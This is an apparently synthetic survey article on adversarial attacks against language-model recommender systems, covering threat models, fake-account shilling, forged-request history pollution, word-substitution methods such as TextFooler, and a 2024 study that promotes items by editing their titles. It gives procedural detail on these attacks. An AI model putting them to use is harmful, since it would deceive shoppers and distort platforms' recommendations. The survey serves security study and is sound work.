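# Adversarial Text and History Attacks on Language-Model Recommender Systems

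## How a language-model recommender uses text, and what an attacker can change

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a particular user will see from a catalogue too large to browse, such as products in a shop, songs, films or news stories. Sellers and publishers have a motive to influence these picks because a recommendation can bring them money or attention. An adversarial attack on a recommender is a deliberate change to its inputs or training data that changes what it recommends. The attacks in this field exploit the fairly recent use of large language models (the kind of model behind chatbots) as recommenders. These models base their recommendations on text, and outsiders write much of that text.

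Older recommenders can work almost entirely without text. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the classical scheme, in which each user and each item has an ID number. The system learns a vector (a list of values) for each ID from past clicks and ratings. A function $f(u,i)$ turns the vectors of user $u$ and item $i$ into a matching score, and the system recommends the $k$ items with the highest scores. Many versions add text or images as extra features, but the simplest ones don't use a kettle's title, so the seller can move the kettle up the list only by producing clicks and ratings, real or fake. A recommender built on a language model usually receives the title as input, so changing the title can change the score without any new clicks.

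### From a history to a prompt, and from an answer to a ranking

The platform first has to turn its records into text. *CheatAgent* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example prompt that opens with "What is the top recommended item for User_637" and then lists the user's past items, starting with item_1009 and ending with item_4045. The correct output is item_1072. The fixed wording is the prompt template, which the platform writes once and reuses for every user. User_637 identifies the user, and the listed items are the history, an ordered list of what the user has clicked on, bought or rated. In the paper's notation, the input is $X = [P; u; V^u]$, for template, user and history, and the desired output is $Y$. Other designs use titles instead of item numbers, and many add the title of one candidate item for the model to judge.

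The model produces "item_1072" as a string of tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text, and it assigns each token a probability given the input and the tokens before it. Training raises the probability of the item that the user really chose next. More exactly, it minimises the average negative log-probability of the right tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}(X,Y) = -\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|Y|}\log p(Y_t \mid X, Y_{<t})$$

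If the right answer has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39)/2 = 1.04. If both probabilities are 0.9, the loss is 0.11. An attacker who wants bad recommendations can use the same formula to raise the loss instead of lowering it.

To get a ranked list instead of a single item, the platform can run a beam search. At each step, the program extends the partial answers by one token and keeps only the $B$ most probable, so it ends with $B$ complete item names in order of probability. The platform can also ask the model a yes-or-no question about each candidate and sort the candidates by the probability of "yes". This takes a separate run of the model for every candidate, which is fine for twenty items but requires a lot of computation for a catalogue of twelve thousand. A third method uses the language model only as an encoder, without generating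 anything. The model turns the history into one vector and each item's text into another, and the platform ranks the items by how close their vectors are to the history vector.

### The four usual victims

The early experiments used four designs from 2022 and 2023 as the victim, the system under attack. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) attacked all four in *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation*, and Ning and colleagues attacked P5 and TALLRec.

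**P5.** Geng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendation as Language Processing (RLP)*, built P5 by training T5, a text-to-text model, on recommendation tasks phrased as prompts. The larger of its two versions has only 223 million parameters. Items typically appear as identifiers such as "item_7391", which the tokenizer splits into four pieces ("item", "_", "73" and "91"). P5 adds a signal that marks the pieces as parts of one word. To predict the next item, it runs a beam search with $B = 20$ over the whole catalogue. For some other prompts, it ranks 100 candidates by the probability it assigns to "yes".

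Item identifiers can carry information, because items whose numbers start alike can share a token. Ning and colleagues tried two ways of numbering the films in MovieLens-1M, a standard dataset of film ratings. Without any attack, P5 had the right film among its top five in 21.2% of test cases with sequential numbering and 10.6% with random numbering. Some versions of P5 also use item text. The P5 prompt that Zhang and colleagues show contains the user's identifier and the candidate item's *title*, so a seller's wording can affect it. The version in the User_637 example uses only identifiers, so editing a title could not affect it. Two attacks "on P5" may therefore target rather different systems.

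*TALLRec* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trains LLaMA-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, to predict whether a user will enjoy a new item, given the titles of items the user liked and disliked. In the paper's example, the user liked *The Godfather* and disliked *Star Wars*, and the correct answer for *Iron Man* is "No". Each prompt holds ten earlier items, and a film rating above 3 counts as a like. The training uses LoRA, which freezes the original model and adjusts only small added matrices, about a thousandth of the parameters. Some such training seems necessary, because when Bao and colleagues tested ChatGPT on the task without it, ChatGPT either refused to answer or predicted a like every time.

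**RecFormer.** Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Text Is All You Need*, dispensed with item numbers altogether. They flatten each item's attributes into a "sentence" of names and values (title, brand, colour: black), and a history becomes a sequence of such sentences with the most recent first. An encoder modelled on Longformer, a language model for long documents, turns the history into a vector $h_s$ and each item, separately, into a vector $h_i$. The score is the cosine similarity of the two,

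$$r_{i,s} = \frac{h_i^{\top} h_s}{\lVert h_i\rVert\,\lVert h_s\rVert},$$

which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Since the program can encode all items in advance, RecFormer can rank the entire catalogue for every user. But the text alone determines an item's vector. A seller who edits a title moves the item relative to all users at once, and no record of past clicks attached to the item holds it in place.

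*CoLLM* (Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds the click information that text-only designs leave out. A conventional recommender outside the language model learns vectors for users and items, and the system maps these into the language model's token embedding space. The prompt contains the titles from the user's history, the candidate's title, and the mapped vectors for the user and the candidate. The model then answers yes or no. In principle, the vectors should dilute the effect of an edited title, because the edit doesn't change them.

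These systems are old and small by 2026 standards. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes recommenders that generate semantic identifiers (short codes derived from an item's content, in place of arbitrary numbers), as well as agents that keep a memory of the user and call search tools. In other designs, the language model only supplies features to a conventional recommender. The paper's examples of industrial use are ByteDance's HLLM, Kuaishou's OneRec and Amazon's Rufus. Text can enter all of these designs, so they probably share the general weakness, but the effects may well differ in size from those measured on P5 or a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA.

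### Measuring damage and promotion

The usual test of a next-item recommender, which Geng and colleagues also use, hides the last item in each user's history and checks where the model ranks it. Suppose the hidden item is a kettle, and the recommender ranks a shop's five items for that user in this order: lamp, kettle, tent, drum, scarf.

The hit ratio, H@k, is the share of test cases in which the hidden item is among the top $k$. The kettle ranks second, so this user counts as a miss for H@1 and a hit for H@3. NDCG@k (normalised discounted cumulative gain, which some papers shorten to N@k) gives more credit for a higher rank. With one correct item at rank $r$, NDCG@k is $1/\log_2(r+1)$ if $r \le k$ and zero otherwise. The kettle scores $1/\log_2 3 \approx 0.63$ on NDCG@3, and would have scored 1 in first place.

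Both measures depend heavily on how many items compete. The smaller P5 reached an H@10 of 0.066 on Amazon beauty products when it had to find the next item among all 12,101. It reached 0.344 with its best prompt on the related task of picking one item out of 100. Random guessing would score 0.0008 on the first task and 0.10 on the second, so the lower figure is arguably more impressive.

TALLRec judges one item at a time, so Bao and colleagues use AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen liked item above a randomly chosen disliked one. If the user likes the kettle and the tent and dislikes the other three items, there are six pairs of one liked and one disliked item. The kettle and the tent each rank above the drum and the scarf but below the lamp, so four of the six pairs are in the right order and the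 AUC is 0.67. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. TALLRec also scored 0.67 on films after training on 64 examples, while the conventional recommenders that Bao and colleagues trained on the same examples scored between 0.50 and 0.52. This is a real advantage, but TALLRec is still a mediocre recommender even before an attack.

For the damage from an attack, Ning and colleagues compute an attack success rate (ASR), the relative fall in any of these measures:

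$$\text{ASR} = 1 - \frac{\text{value under attack}}{\text{clean value}}$$

If an attack pushes the kettle from second place to fourth, NDCG@5 falls from 0.63 to 0.43, which makes the ASR 0.32. Measured on H@5, the ASR is 0, because fourth place is still in the top five. On H@3 it is 1. Real experiments average each metric over all test cases before dividing, so the jumps are less abrupt, but the choice of cut-off still matters. AUC has a floor of 0.5 in practice, so an attack that reduces a victim with an AUC of 0.67 to pure guessing has an ASR of only 0.25, even though nothing useful remains. The ASR is negative when an edit happens to improve the recommendations. In much other security research, ASR instead means the share of attempts that succeed.

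None of this measures whether a promotion succeeded. The scarf's seller wants the scarf on more lists and does not care where the kettle ranks. Zhang and colleagues measure promotion with the exposure rate, the fraction of all users whose top-$K$ list contains the target item, with $K = 50$ unless they state otherwise. In the toy shop, suppose four users each see a list of two items. If the scarf is on one list, its exposure rate is 0.25. If a new title puts it on three, the rate rises to 0.75, a relative improvement of 200%.

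Real exposure rates are tiny. If every list has 50 places, the average item in a catalogue of $N$ items has an exposure rate of $50/N$, which is 0.0027 for the 18,357 sports products in one of the Amazon datasets. The target items of Zhang and colleagues started close to this average, at 0.0028. An increase of several hundred per cent is a large commercial gain for the seller, but most users would still never see the item.

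Zhang and colleagues could not rank the full catalogue with P5, TALLRec or CoLLM, so for these models they report "purchasing propensity", the predicted probability that a user will choose the item, averaged over users. If the model gives the scarf probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5 for the four users, its propensity is 0.35. An increase in propensity is weaker evidence of promotion than an increase in exposure, because an attack could raise the scarf's average to 0.45 without changing any user's list if the items ahead of it all have a probability of 0.6.

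### What the attacker wants, edits and sees

A threat model for an attack on a recommender specifies the attacker's goal, which part of the input or data the attacker can edit, whether the edit comes before or after training, and how much of the recommender the attacker can observe. Papers differ on these points, and a high success rate under assumptions that favor the attacker may matter less than a low one under strict assumptions.

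As to the goal, an untargeted attack makes recommendations worse in general. Ning and colleagues formalise it as a search for the perturbation $\delta$ that turns the input $X$ into the $\hat{X}$ with the highest loss $\mathcal{L}(\hat{X}, Y)$, subject to a perturbation budget, the largest number of words or items the attacker may change. A promotion attack tries to have one chosen item recommended to more users. Zhang and colleagues look for the new title $t'_i$ of item $i$ that maximises the average predicted score over a group of users,

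$$\arg\max_{t'_i}\; \mathbb{E}_{u}\, f_\theta(P'_{u,i}),$$

where $P'_{u,i}$ is the prompt with the new title in it and $f_\theta$ is the victim. Demotion of a rival's item is the same thing with the sign reversed, and Wang and colleagues list it among the aims of both fake data and altered text. The goals imply opposite attitudes to overall quality. A saboteur wants it to drop. A promoter wants everything except the target to stay normal, because a general decline might draw the platform's attention, and Zhang and colleagues accordingly treat an unchanged NDCG as a mark of success.

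What the attacker can edit depends mostly on who the attacker is.

| Editable part | Where it appears | Plausible attacker | Likely goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt template | The fixed wording around User_637 and the items | An insider at the platform, or an intruder on its servers | Damage |
| History of a real user | item_1009, ..., item_4045 | Someone who controls that person's session, for instance with a stolen password or a malicious browser extension | Damage, or promotion to that one user |
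| Histories of invented users | The training data | The owner of fake accounts | Promotion or damage |
| Item text | Titles and descriptions in TALLRec, RecFormer and CoLLM | The seller or publisher | Promotion |

These changes are not equally easy to make. Sellers routinely edit their own titles with the platform's permission, so an attack through item text looks like ordinary marketing from outside. The title can also enter prompts both as a candidate and, for people who have already bought the item, as part of their history. Fake accounts take more effort and have less reach than one might think. An invented user's history appears in that user's own prompts and does not change the prompt of User_637, so it affects real people only once the platform trains on it. To insert items into a real person's history, the attacker has to act as that person or make the person click. The assumption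 that an attacker can change the template is the hardest to defend, because anyone who can rewrite it has already broken in and could do simpler and worse things than add a few odd words.

Evasion attacks change the input to a model that is already trained, while poisoning attacks change the data a model will be trained on. Editing an item's title is an evasion attack, and it takes effect the next time the platform feeds the title to the model. Fake accounts work mainly by poisoning, so the attacker has to wait for the next training run. The two types can overlap because platforms retrain their models, and a title edited today may be in next month's training data.

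Finally, attacks differ in what the attacker can see. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show which small changes to the input would raise the loss or the score most. This is realistic for an insider, or when a platform runs a published model unchanged. Probability access, also called soft-label black-box access, lets the attacker send inputs to the victim and read its output probabilities or scores. Ning and colleagues assume this access, and the search methods in Zhang and colleagues also rely on repeated queries that return a score. An ordinary customer has list-only access and sees which items the shop recommends, but not their probabilities. An attacker who can observe nothing must either write text that recommenders in general tend to score highly or train a surrogate model, which imitates the victim and which the attacker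 can query without limit. The attack must then transfer, meaning that it works on a model other than the one the attacker developed it against.

Zhang and colleagues concede that querying a large real platform many times is difficult. The formulas also require information that a real attacker would not have. The loss $\mathcal{L}(\hat{X}, Y)$ contains $Y$, the item the user is about to choose. An experimenter has it in the test data, but a real saboteur would have to guess it. The promotion objective averages over users whose scores a seller cannot read, so she would have to estimate that average from the few test accounts she can keep open.

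## Fake accounts and word substitution before 2024

Attacks on language-model recommenders from 2024 onward draw on two lines of research that predate the use of language models as recommenders. Researchers in recommender security had developed ways to fake users and their histories, but these methods used only item numbers and ratings. In language processing, researchers had learned to fool text classifiers by changing a few words or letters.

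### Fake users written by rule

A shilling attack creates fake accounts whose ratings change what a recommender shows to real people. Some papers call it profile injection or data poisoning. *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) listed three possible aims: to "push" an item (a promotion attack), to "nuke" it so that fewer people see it, or to damage the whole system until users stop trusting it (an untargeted attack).

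They attacked two forms of collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's taste from the ratings of similar people or similar items. In the user-user form, the predicted rating of user $u$ for item $i$ is

$$p_{u,i} = \bar r_u + \frac{\sum_{v} w_{u,v}\,(r_{v,i} - \bar r_v)}{\sum_{v} |w_{u,v}|},$$

where $\bar r_u$ is the user's average rating and $w_{u,v}$ is the similarity between users $u$ and $v$. The sums run over the 20 most similar users who have rated the item. A fake user therefore has to resemble many real users and rate the target well above its own average. If that average is 3.6 stars and the target gets 5, the fake user pulls the prediction towards the real user's average plus 1.4.

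Lam and Riedl wrote two kinds of fake user. A RandomBot draws its ratings for all other films from a normal distribution with the site's overall mean of 3.6 and standard deviation of 1.1. An AverageBot centres each rating on that film's average. An attacker can write a RandomBot with only a rough idea of how people rate on the site, but an AverageBot requires every film's average. Film sites often publish these averages.

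The experiments used ratings by 7,463 people on the film site MovieLens and 22 target films. With 100 AverageBots, the predicted ratings of the targets rose by 1.30 stars on average. A user's top 40 contained an average of 0.57 target films before the attack and about 11.5 after it. The same attack had much less effect on the item-item form, which compares items instead of users, and raised this number only from 0.24 to about 0.52. No attack increased the average prediction error by more than 0.023 stars, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would probably have missed them all. However, each bot rated every film on the site, which is not normal user behaviour.

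*Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical fake profile as one that rates the target item, a few selected items that serve the attacker's purpose, and some filler items that make the account look ordinary. In a random attack, the profile has no selected items and the fillers get random ratings. A bandwagon attack selects the most popular items and gives them top ratings, so the fake user resembles many real ones. A segment attack targets one group of customers. For example, to promote a scarf to campers, the fake users would give five stars to the scarf and a tent, and one star to the fillers.

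An attacker has to know which items are popular to run a bandwagon attack. Zhang and colleagues call this white-box access because popularity is a fact about the training data. But the attacker doesn't need the model's parameters or gradients, and a public bestseller list might well be enough.

### Learned profiles and trained attackers

Profiles generated by fixed rules don't reflect a real person's taste, and detectors can exploit this. AUSH, which Lin and colleagues proposed in 2020, instead uses a real user as a template and keeps a random sample of that user's ratings as filler. A neural network called the generator takes this sample and produces ratings for the selected items, and the program adds a top rating for the target. The generator is part of a generative adversarial network, in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish real profiles from fake ones while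 the generator learns to produce profiles that the discriminator misclassifies. The training also rewards the generator for reproducing the template user's actual ratings of the selected items.

Lin and colleagues added 50 fake profiles to a MovieLens dataset with 943 users. When the victim was a matrix-factorisation model, which represents users and items by short vectors, AUSH put the target in the top ten of 18.5% of users. An average attack, which works like the AverageBot from 2004, did so for 17.9%. Against a neural version of the model, the figures were 17.0% and 11.1%. The paper calls these figures hit ratios, but they are exposure rates, because they count appearances of the target. AUSH's advantage in promotion thus depends heavily on the victim, and it was small against the simpler model. Stealth is the stronger argument for AUSH, because the detector that Lin and colleagues tested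 could hardly find its profiles.

Nothing in AUSH's basic training checks whether the target actually rises. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles*, added such a check in a successor called Leg-UP. The attacker trains a surrogate recommender on the real and fake ratings together, and then adjusts the generator to minimise

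$$\mathcal{L}_{gen} = -\sum_{u} \log \frac{\exp \tilde{x}_{u,t}}{\sum_{j} \exp \tilde{x}_{u,j}},$$

where $\tilde{x}_{u,j}$ is the surrogate's predicted rating of item $j$ for user $u$, and $t$ is the target. The loss falls when the target's score rises relative to the scores of all other items. The calculation is expensive because every change to the fake profiles changes the surrogate, which then needs more training. Leg-UP saves effort by tracing the effect of a change through only the last training step.

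Leg-UP also learns how generously each fake user should rate items. It might convert a preference of 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1 into five stars for an ordinary user and four for a harsh critic, whereas AUSH rounds every user's preferences in the same way.

AUSH and Leg-UP both assume that the attacker can see who rated what, but not the model. Lin and colleagues defend this by pointing to Yelp and Dianping, two review sites where users' pages are public. The assumption seems much less plausible for a shop that bases its recommendations on private clicks and purchases.

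Attacks based on reinforcement learning replace some of this knowledge with trial and error. An agent builds a fake history one step at a time, injects it, and receives a reward if the victim then recommends the target more often. Over many rounds, it learns to make the choices that earned rewards. Ning and colleagues name three such systems, PoisonRec, KGAttack and CopyAttack, which need access only to the victim's inputs and outputs. CopyAttack also needs the histories of real users from another platform with some of the same items, which it reuses. KGAttack selects items with the help of a knowledge graph, a database of facts about items and the links between them. Lin and colleagues object that PoisonRec needs periodic feedback from the victim, which most recommenders don't provide.

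None of these methods, from RandomBot to CopyAttack, can edit a title. They output item numbers, sometimes with ratings, and a table of users' ratings has no field for changed text. This limitation didn't matter while the targeted recommenders also ignored text. Ning and colleagues add that reinforcement-learning agents start from scratch and lack the general knowledge that helps in choosing words. Zhang and colleagues later tried several shilling attacks on recommenders that use titles, and the attacks had little effect.

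### Adding activity to another person's history

A fake account changes other people's recommendations only through training. In *Take This Personally*, Xing, Meng and colleagues (2013) instead added activity directly to the histories of real users of YouTube, Google and Amazon, which they called a pollution attack. The attacker works out how a service uses past activity, chooses "seed" activity that should lead to the desired recommendation, and then makes the victim's browser submit it.

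The last step used cross-site request forgery. The victim visits a web page that the attacker controls, and hidden code on the page makes the browser send a request to a site such as YouTube. The browser attaches the victim's login cookie, so YouTube records the request as the victim's own. The attacker doesn't need the victim's password or a flaw in the browser.

On YouTube, the seeds were videos that people often watched with the target videos. The attacker forged two requests for each seed, one to record that the user had started the video and another to record a long viewing. For a video that might be recommended instead of a target, the attacker sent only the first request, because YouTube didn't recommend videos that a user had already seen. The attack worked for all 100 channels that Xing and colleagues tried to promote to new accounts. It was weaker on 22 volunteers with long histories.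 Of these, 14 found a target video among the suggestions each time they watched one of three videos. Longer histories seemed to offer some protection, but YouTube still recommended the targets nearly 80% of the time to one account with almost 3,500 earlier views.

Google's search results depended on recent searches and, more weakly, on long-term history. Forged searches raised 44% of the target pages that were among the first ten results but not at the top, and moved 28% of those on the second or third page to the first page. When Xing and colleagues counted only improvements that lasted through 20 unrelated searches, the figures fell to 17% and less than 1%. Amazon kept the relevant browsing history in the browser, so an attacker could alter recommendations even for a customer who had not signed in. *Your Online Interests*, a later paper on targeted advertising, reports that polluted profiles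 could influence up to 74% of the ad impressions based on products a user had viewed, and 12% of those based on general interests.

These results are old, and browsers have since restricted the cookies that forged requests depend on, so this route is probably harder now. They still show that an attacker could edit a real person's history without breaking into the account. If a recommender copies its click log into a prompt, a forged click appears as another item in User_637's list.

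### The four parts of an attack on text

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of text, for example "positive" or "negative" to a review. The attacker wants a small edit that changes the label while a human reader would still give the original one. Zhang and colleagues describe such attacks in a scheme from TextAttack, a software library that Morris and colleagues published in 2020. The scheme has four parts:

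- The *goal function* scores an edited text, for instance by how far the probability of the original label has fallen.
- The *constraints* reject unacceptable edits, such as ones that change the meaning too much.
- The *transformation* produces candidate edits, such as misspellings or synonyms.
- The *search method* decides which words to change and which candidates to keep.

A common search method, greedy search with word-importance ranking, requires access only to the classifier's output probabilities. The program deletes or masks each word in turn, records the new probability, and ranks the words by how much the probability changed. It then tries edits to the most important word, keeps the best permitted one, and moves down the ranking until the label changes or the words run out.

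The well-known attacks differ mainly in their transformations and constraints. The examples below apply them to one title from the Amazon toys data, "Little People Surprise Sounds Fun Park", using the settings of Zhang and colleagues.

**DeepWordBug** (2018) ranks words by importance, then swaps two neighbouring letters in an important word, or replaces, deletes or inserts a letter. In the example, "People" becomes "ePople". A person can still read this, but the tokenizer splits it into different pieces, so the model may no longer recognise the word. A limit of 30 on the edit distance (the number of single-character changes) is meant to keep the text recognisable, but this is very loose for a 38-character title.

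**PuncAttack** (2023) inserts punctuation into words without changing the letters, as in "P-eople". This has a similar effect on the tokenizer to changing letters, but the original word is easier to recognise.

TextFooler (2020) replaces whole words. For each important word, it considers up to 50 neighbours in a vector space where words with related meanings lie close together. It rejects a candidate if its cosine similarity to the original is below 0.6 or its part of speech doesn't fit, although it allows swaps between nouns and verbs. A separate model then compares the old and new sentences, whose similarity must be at least 0.84. It replaced "People" with "Inhabitants", a reasonable synonym but a poor edit, because Little People is the name of a toy range. The constraints measure general similarity of meaning and don't check for brand names.

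**BERT-Attack** (2020) gets its replacement words from BERT, a language model trained to fill gaps in sentences. It takes the 48 words BERT rates most likely in the chosen position and discards any that reduce the sentence's similarity to the original below 0.8. Since BERT considers the surrounding words, the replacements usually fit the context, but they needn't be synonyms. For example, BERT-Attack changed "Little People" to "Little joe".

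**BAE**, which Garg and Ramakrishnan published in 2020, also uses BERT but can add words as well as replace them. It deletes each word in turn to rank the words by importance, then replaces an important word with a mask, or inserts a mask beside it, and uses BERT to generate candidates to fill it. It discards candidates that change the meaning too much, then keeps one that flips the label or, if none does, the one that most reduces the original label's probability. Inserting words leaves the original ones intact, which might suit a seller who has to keep a brand name.

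### One title and one substitution

Suppose a shop uses a classifier to label listings as "budget" or "premium", and a seller wants "Simple Grey Wool Scarf" to count as premium. All the scores in this example are invented. The classifier gives the title a probability of 0.70 for "budget", and the attacker deletes each word in turn:

| Deleted word | Probability of "budget" | Fall from 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
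| Simple | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Grey | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Scarf | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Wool | 0.79 | −0.09 |

"Simple" contributes most to the scarf's "budget" label, so the program tries to replace it first. The candidate replacements from the word vectors are "easy", "plain" and "understated". The program rejects "easy" without running the classifier because the sentence similarity is 0.78, below TextFooler's minimum of 0.84. "Plain" raises the probability of "budget" to 0.73. "Understated" lowers it to 0.46, which changes the label to "premium" and ends the search.

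The attack took seven queries: one for the original title, four for the deletions and two for the candidates. If "understated" had reached only 0.60, the program would have kept it and gone on to "Grey". Longer titles and candidate lists quickly increase the number of queries, and word-level methods may have dozens of candidates for every word.

### From one label to many users

Most of this procedure works on a recommender without much change. The search needs a number to improve, and this can just as well be a recommendation score as the probability of a label. Zhang and colleagues kept the transformations and constraints and replaced the goal function with an average over users. Importance ranking carries over too, even to inputs that aren't words. Ning and colleagues mask one word or history item at a time and compute

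$$I_i = \mathcal{L}(X_{\text{MASK}_i}, Y) - \mathcal{L}(X, Y),$$

so a large $I_i$ marks a part of the prompt that the correct recommendation depends on.

In their shilling papers of 2020 and 2022, Lin and colleagues argued that attacks on text and images would not transfer directly to recommenders. One reason was that a recommendation draws on many ratings by many people, so an attacker can't succeed by altering a single data point, as they can with an image. This argument is good for collaborative filtering but much weaker when the model reads titles, because a title is a single data point that affects every user's score.

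Their other objection is stronger: a recommender has to rank the item, so there is no single label to flip. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three customers have scores of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.40 for "Simple Grey Wool Scarf", and the scarf needs 0.45, 0.33 and 0.45 to get onto their lists. Only the second customer sees it. The word "understated" changes the scores to 0.42, 0.35 and 0.46. The average rises only from 0.40 to 0.41 and the second customer's score falls considerably, but the scarf now appears on two lists instead of one. An attacker searching for the highest average score would see almost no value in this edit.

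The search also has no obvious stopping point. A classifier attack succeeds when the label changes, but an item's exposure can always go a little higher, so the experimenter has to choose a threshold. For RecFormer, Zhang and colleagues required the exposure rate to rise by 0.05, or five more users in every hundred. They estimated the rate from a random tenth of the users, about 3,560 people in their sports dataset, which is far more than a seller's few test accounts.

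## Promoting an item by editing its title (2024)

At the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Zhang and colleagues presented what they believe to be the first attack on language-model recommenders. The attacker is a seller who wants an item to appear on more recommendation lists and edits only its title, after the platform has trained its model. For the strongest versions of the attack, she also has to see how the recommender scores each title she tries.

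The goal is to find the title with the highest average score across users. Only the candidate item's title changes in the prompt, while the titles in users' histories stay the same. Any effect from the new title appearing in past buyers' histories would be additional.

### Three levels of effort

The simplest version adds praise to the end of the title. A program picks a few entries at random from a list of 33, including "great", "perfect", "value" and "!!!". The idea is that words that attract shoppers might also lead the model to recommend the item. This method requires no access to the recommender.

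In the second version, GPT-3.5-turbo rewrites the title, using prompts written by Zhang and colleagues. There are three prompts. One tells the model to act as a marketing expert and make the title more attractive while keeping its substance, another asks for a catchy and unique title, and the third asks for positive words that don't change the meaning. The seller again gets no feedback from the recommender, so the result depends on how GPT-3.5 generally writes advertising copy.

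The third version uses the recommender's feedback. It runs DeepWordBug, PuncAttack, TextFooler and BERT-Attack to raise the recommender's average score for the item, and stops when the item's exposure rate has risen by 0.05 or no words are left to change. P5, TALLRec and CoLLM have no exposure rate, so the threshold for them is a rise in purchasing propensity of 0.3 for P5 and 0.15 for the other two.

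### Results on RecFormer

The experiments used Amazon data on beauty products, toys and sports goods, restricted to users and items with at least five interactions. A random tenth of the items in each category served as targets (about 1,210 of the 12,101 beauty products, for example). The main results are exposure rates in top-50 lists for the published RecFormer weights, without further training on these categories.

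| Title | Exposure, sports | Exposure, beauty | Exposure, toys | Queries per beauty item | Words changed per beauty title |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00282 | 0.00458 | 0.00439 | – | – |
| Praise added | 0.00242 | 0.00389 | 0.00439 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 rewrite | 0.00293 | 0.00583 | 0.00547 | – | – |
| PuncAttack | 0.01138 | 0.01654 | 0.01241 | 73 | 2.8 |
| DeepWordBug | 0.01488 | 0.02134 | 0.01595 | 47 | 3.7 |
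| BERT-Attack | 0.01371 | 0.02705 | 0.01384 | 209 | 3.2 |
| TextFooler | 0.01547 | 0.02844 | 0.02232 | 104 | 3.7 |

Attacks that used feedback raised exposure far more than those that did not. TextFooler multiplied the exposure of beauty products by about six, while the GPT-3.5 rewrites raised exposure by 4% to 27%. In Zhang and colleagues' figures for RecFormer, added praise lowered average exposure in two categories and left it unchanged in the third. This contradicts their statement that even simple word insertion can raise exposure to some extent.

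This pattern suggests that persuasion has little to do with the effect. Changing "People" to "ePople" raised one toy's exposure from 0.0111 to 0.0701, though no shopper would prefer the typo. Any change to a title moves the item's vector in RecFormer, and a search with feedback can keep the edits that move it closer to the vectors of many users. Praise added without feedback is probably about as likely to move it away as closer.

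The search also fell well short of its own threshold for success, a 0.05 rise in exposure, in many cases. The average rise for beauty products was 0.024, less than half of that. Unless many edited titles lost exposure, at least half of the targeted products must have missed the threshold.

### What a 520% gain amounts to

Zhang and colleagues report TextFooler's result on beauty products as a relative improvement of 520%. The dataset has 22,363 users, so the exposure rate of 0.00458 before the attack means that the average target was on about 102 users' lists. After the attack, it was on about 636 lists, or about 3% of the total.

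The percentage is large because the starting exposure rate is low, close to the average of 0.0041 for all beauty products. Changing about four words gives an item roughly seven times the exposure of an average competitor. But the exposure rate counts fiftieth place the same as first, and many of the 534 new users may have the item near the bottom of a list they don't scroll through.

It also seems unlikely that many sellers could get this gain at the same time. If all 1,210 targets reached an exposure rate of 0.02844 together, they would fill 34 of the 50 places on the average list, up from 5.5. That should seriously damage the recommendations, but the reported NDCG@10 fell only from 0.01258 to 0.01224. So the exposure figures probably describe titles edited one at a time, with the rest of the catalogue unchanged. The first seller to use the method might get the full sixfold increase, but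 later sellers would have to compete with other edited titles.

### Fake accounts against the same models

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran four shilling attacks: random, bandwagon, AUSH and Leg-UP. The last two had access to a fifth of the training data. All four targeted a RecFormer model fine-tuned on each category, since fake accounts can only affect a model through training.

The four fake-click attacks had almost no success in promoting items. On beauty products, the exposure rate was 0.00449 without an attack, and all four lowered it, to between 0.00402 and 0.00430. Their best result in any category was a 3.5% gain on sports goods. TextFooler raised the beauty figure to 0.01886 on the same model. The weak fake-click results fit RecFormer's text-only design, in which fake clicks can only shift the weights that all items share.

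More fake accounts helped a little. With 1,000 bandwagon accounts, about 5% of the number of real users in the toys data, exposure rose from 0.00422 to 0.00481, while TextFooler reached 0.01725. The main comparison seems to have used only 100 accounts, as its bandwagon figures for toys are identical to those for 100 accounts in this test. If those accounts had to promote a random tenth of the catalogue, they had to cover almost 1,200 toys and could do little for each. A seller with a single product could use all her accounts to promote it, so the comparison may understate what shilling can do, though I doubt the difference is large enough to close the gap with TextFooler.

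Shilling attacks had more mixed results on the other victim models. The random attack raised TALLRec's purchasing propensity for beauty products from 0.057 to 0.085, and AUSH raised CoLLM's for toys from 0.38 to 0.50. Other combinations sharply lowered propensity, as when the bandwagon attack cut TALLRec's for beauty products to 0.008. TextFooler outperformed every shilling attack in every category, reaching 0.172 and 0.576 in the two cases where shilling worked best.

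Zhang and colleagues also argue that fake accounts are easier to detect because they damage the recommendations as a whole. This is true of TALLRec, where the random shilling attack reduced the AUC on sports goods from 0.585 to 0.536 and TextFooler left it at 0.584. It isn't true of RecFormer on beauty products, where three of the four shilling attacks left a higher NDCG@10 than TextFooler did.

### Fine-tuned models and popular items

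A platform would normally fine-tune RecFormer on its own data before using it, and this made the attack harder. On beauty products, TextFooler's relative gain fell from 520% to 337%, although it used more queries (116 instead of 104) and changed more words (4.5 instead of 3.7). The blind GPT-3.5 rewrites had helped on the untuned model, but on the fine-tuned one they reduced exposure by 18% for beauty products and 9% for toys. Fine-tuning also more than doubled the clean NDCG@10, from 0.013 to 0.030, so the headline result, which used the untuned model, comes from a rather poor recommender.

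Tuning didn't always add resistance. On toys, PuncAttack and BERT-Attack gained about as much against the tuned model as against the untuned one. On MIND-small, a dataset of news articles, TextFooler raised a headline's exposure on a fine-tuned RecFormer from 0.0072 to 0.0456, a gain of 531%. Zhang and colleagues point out that the same method could spread false or slanted news.

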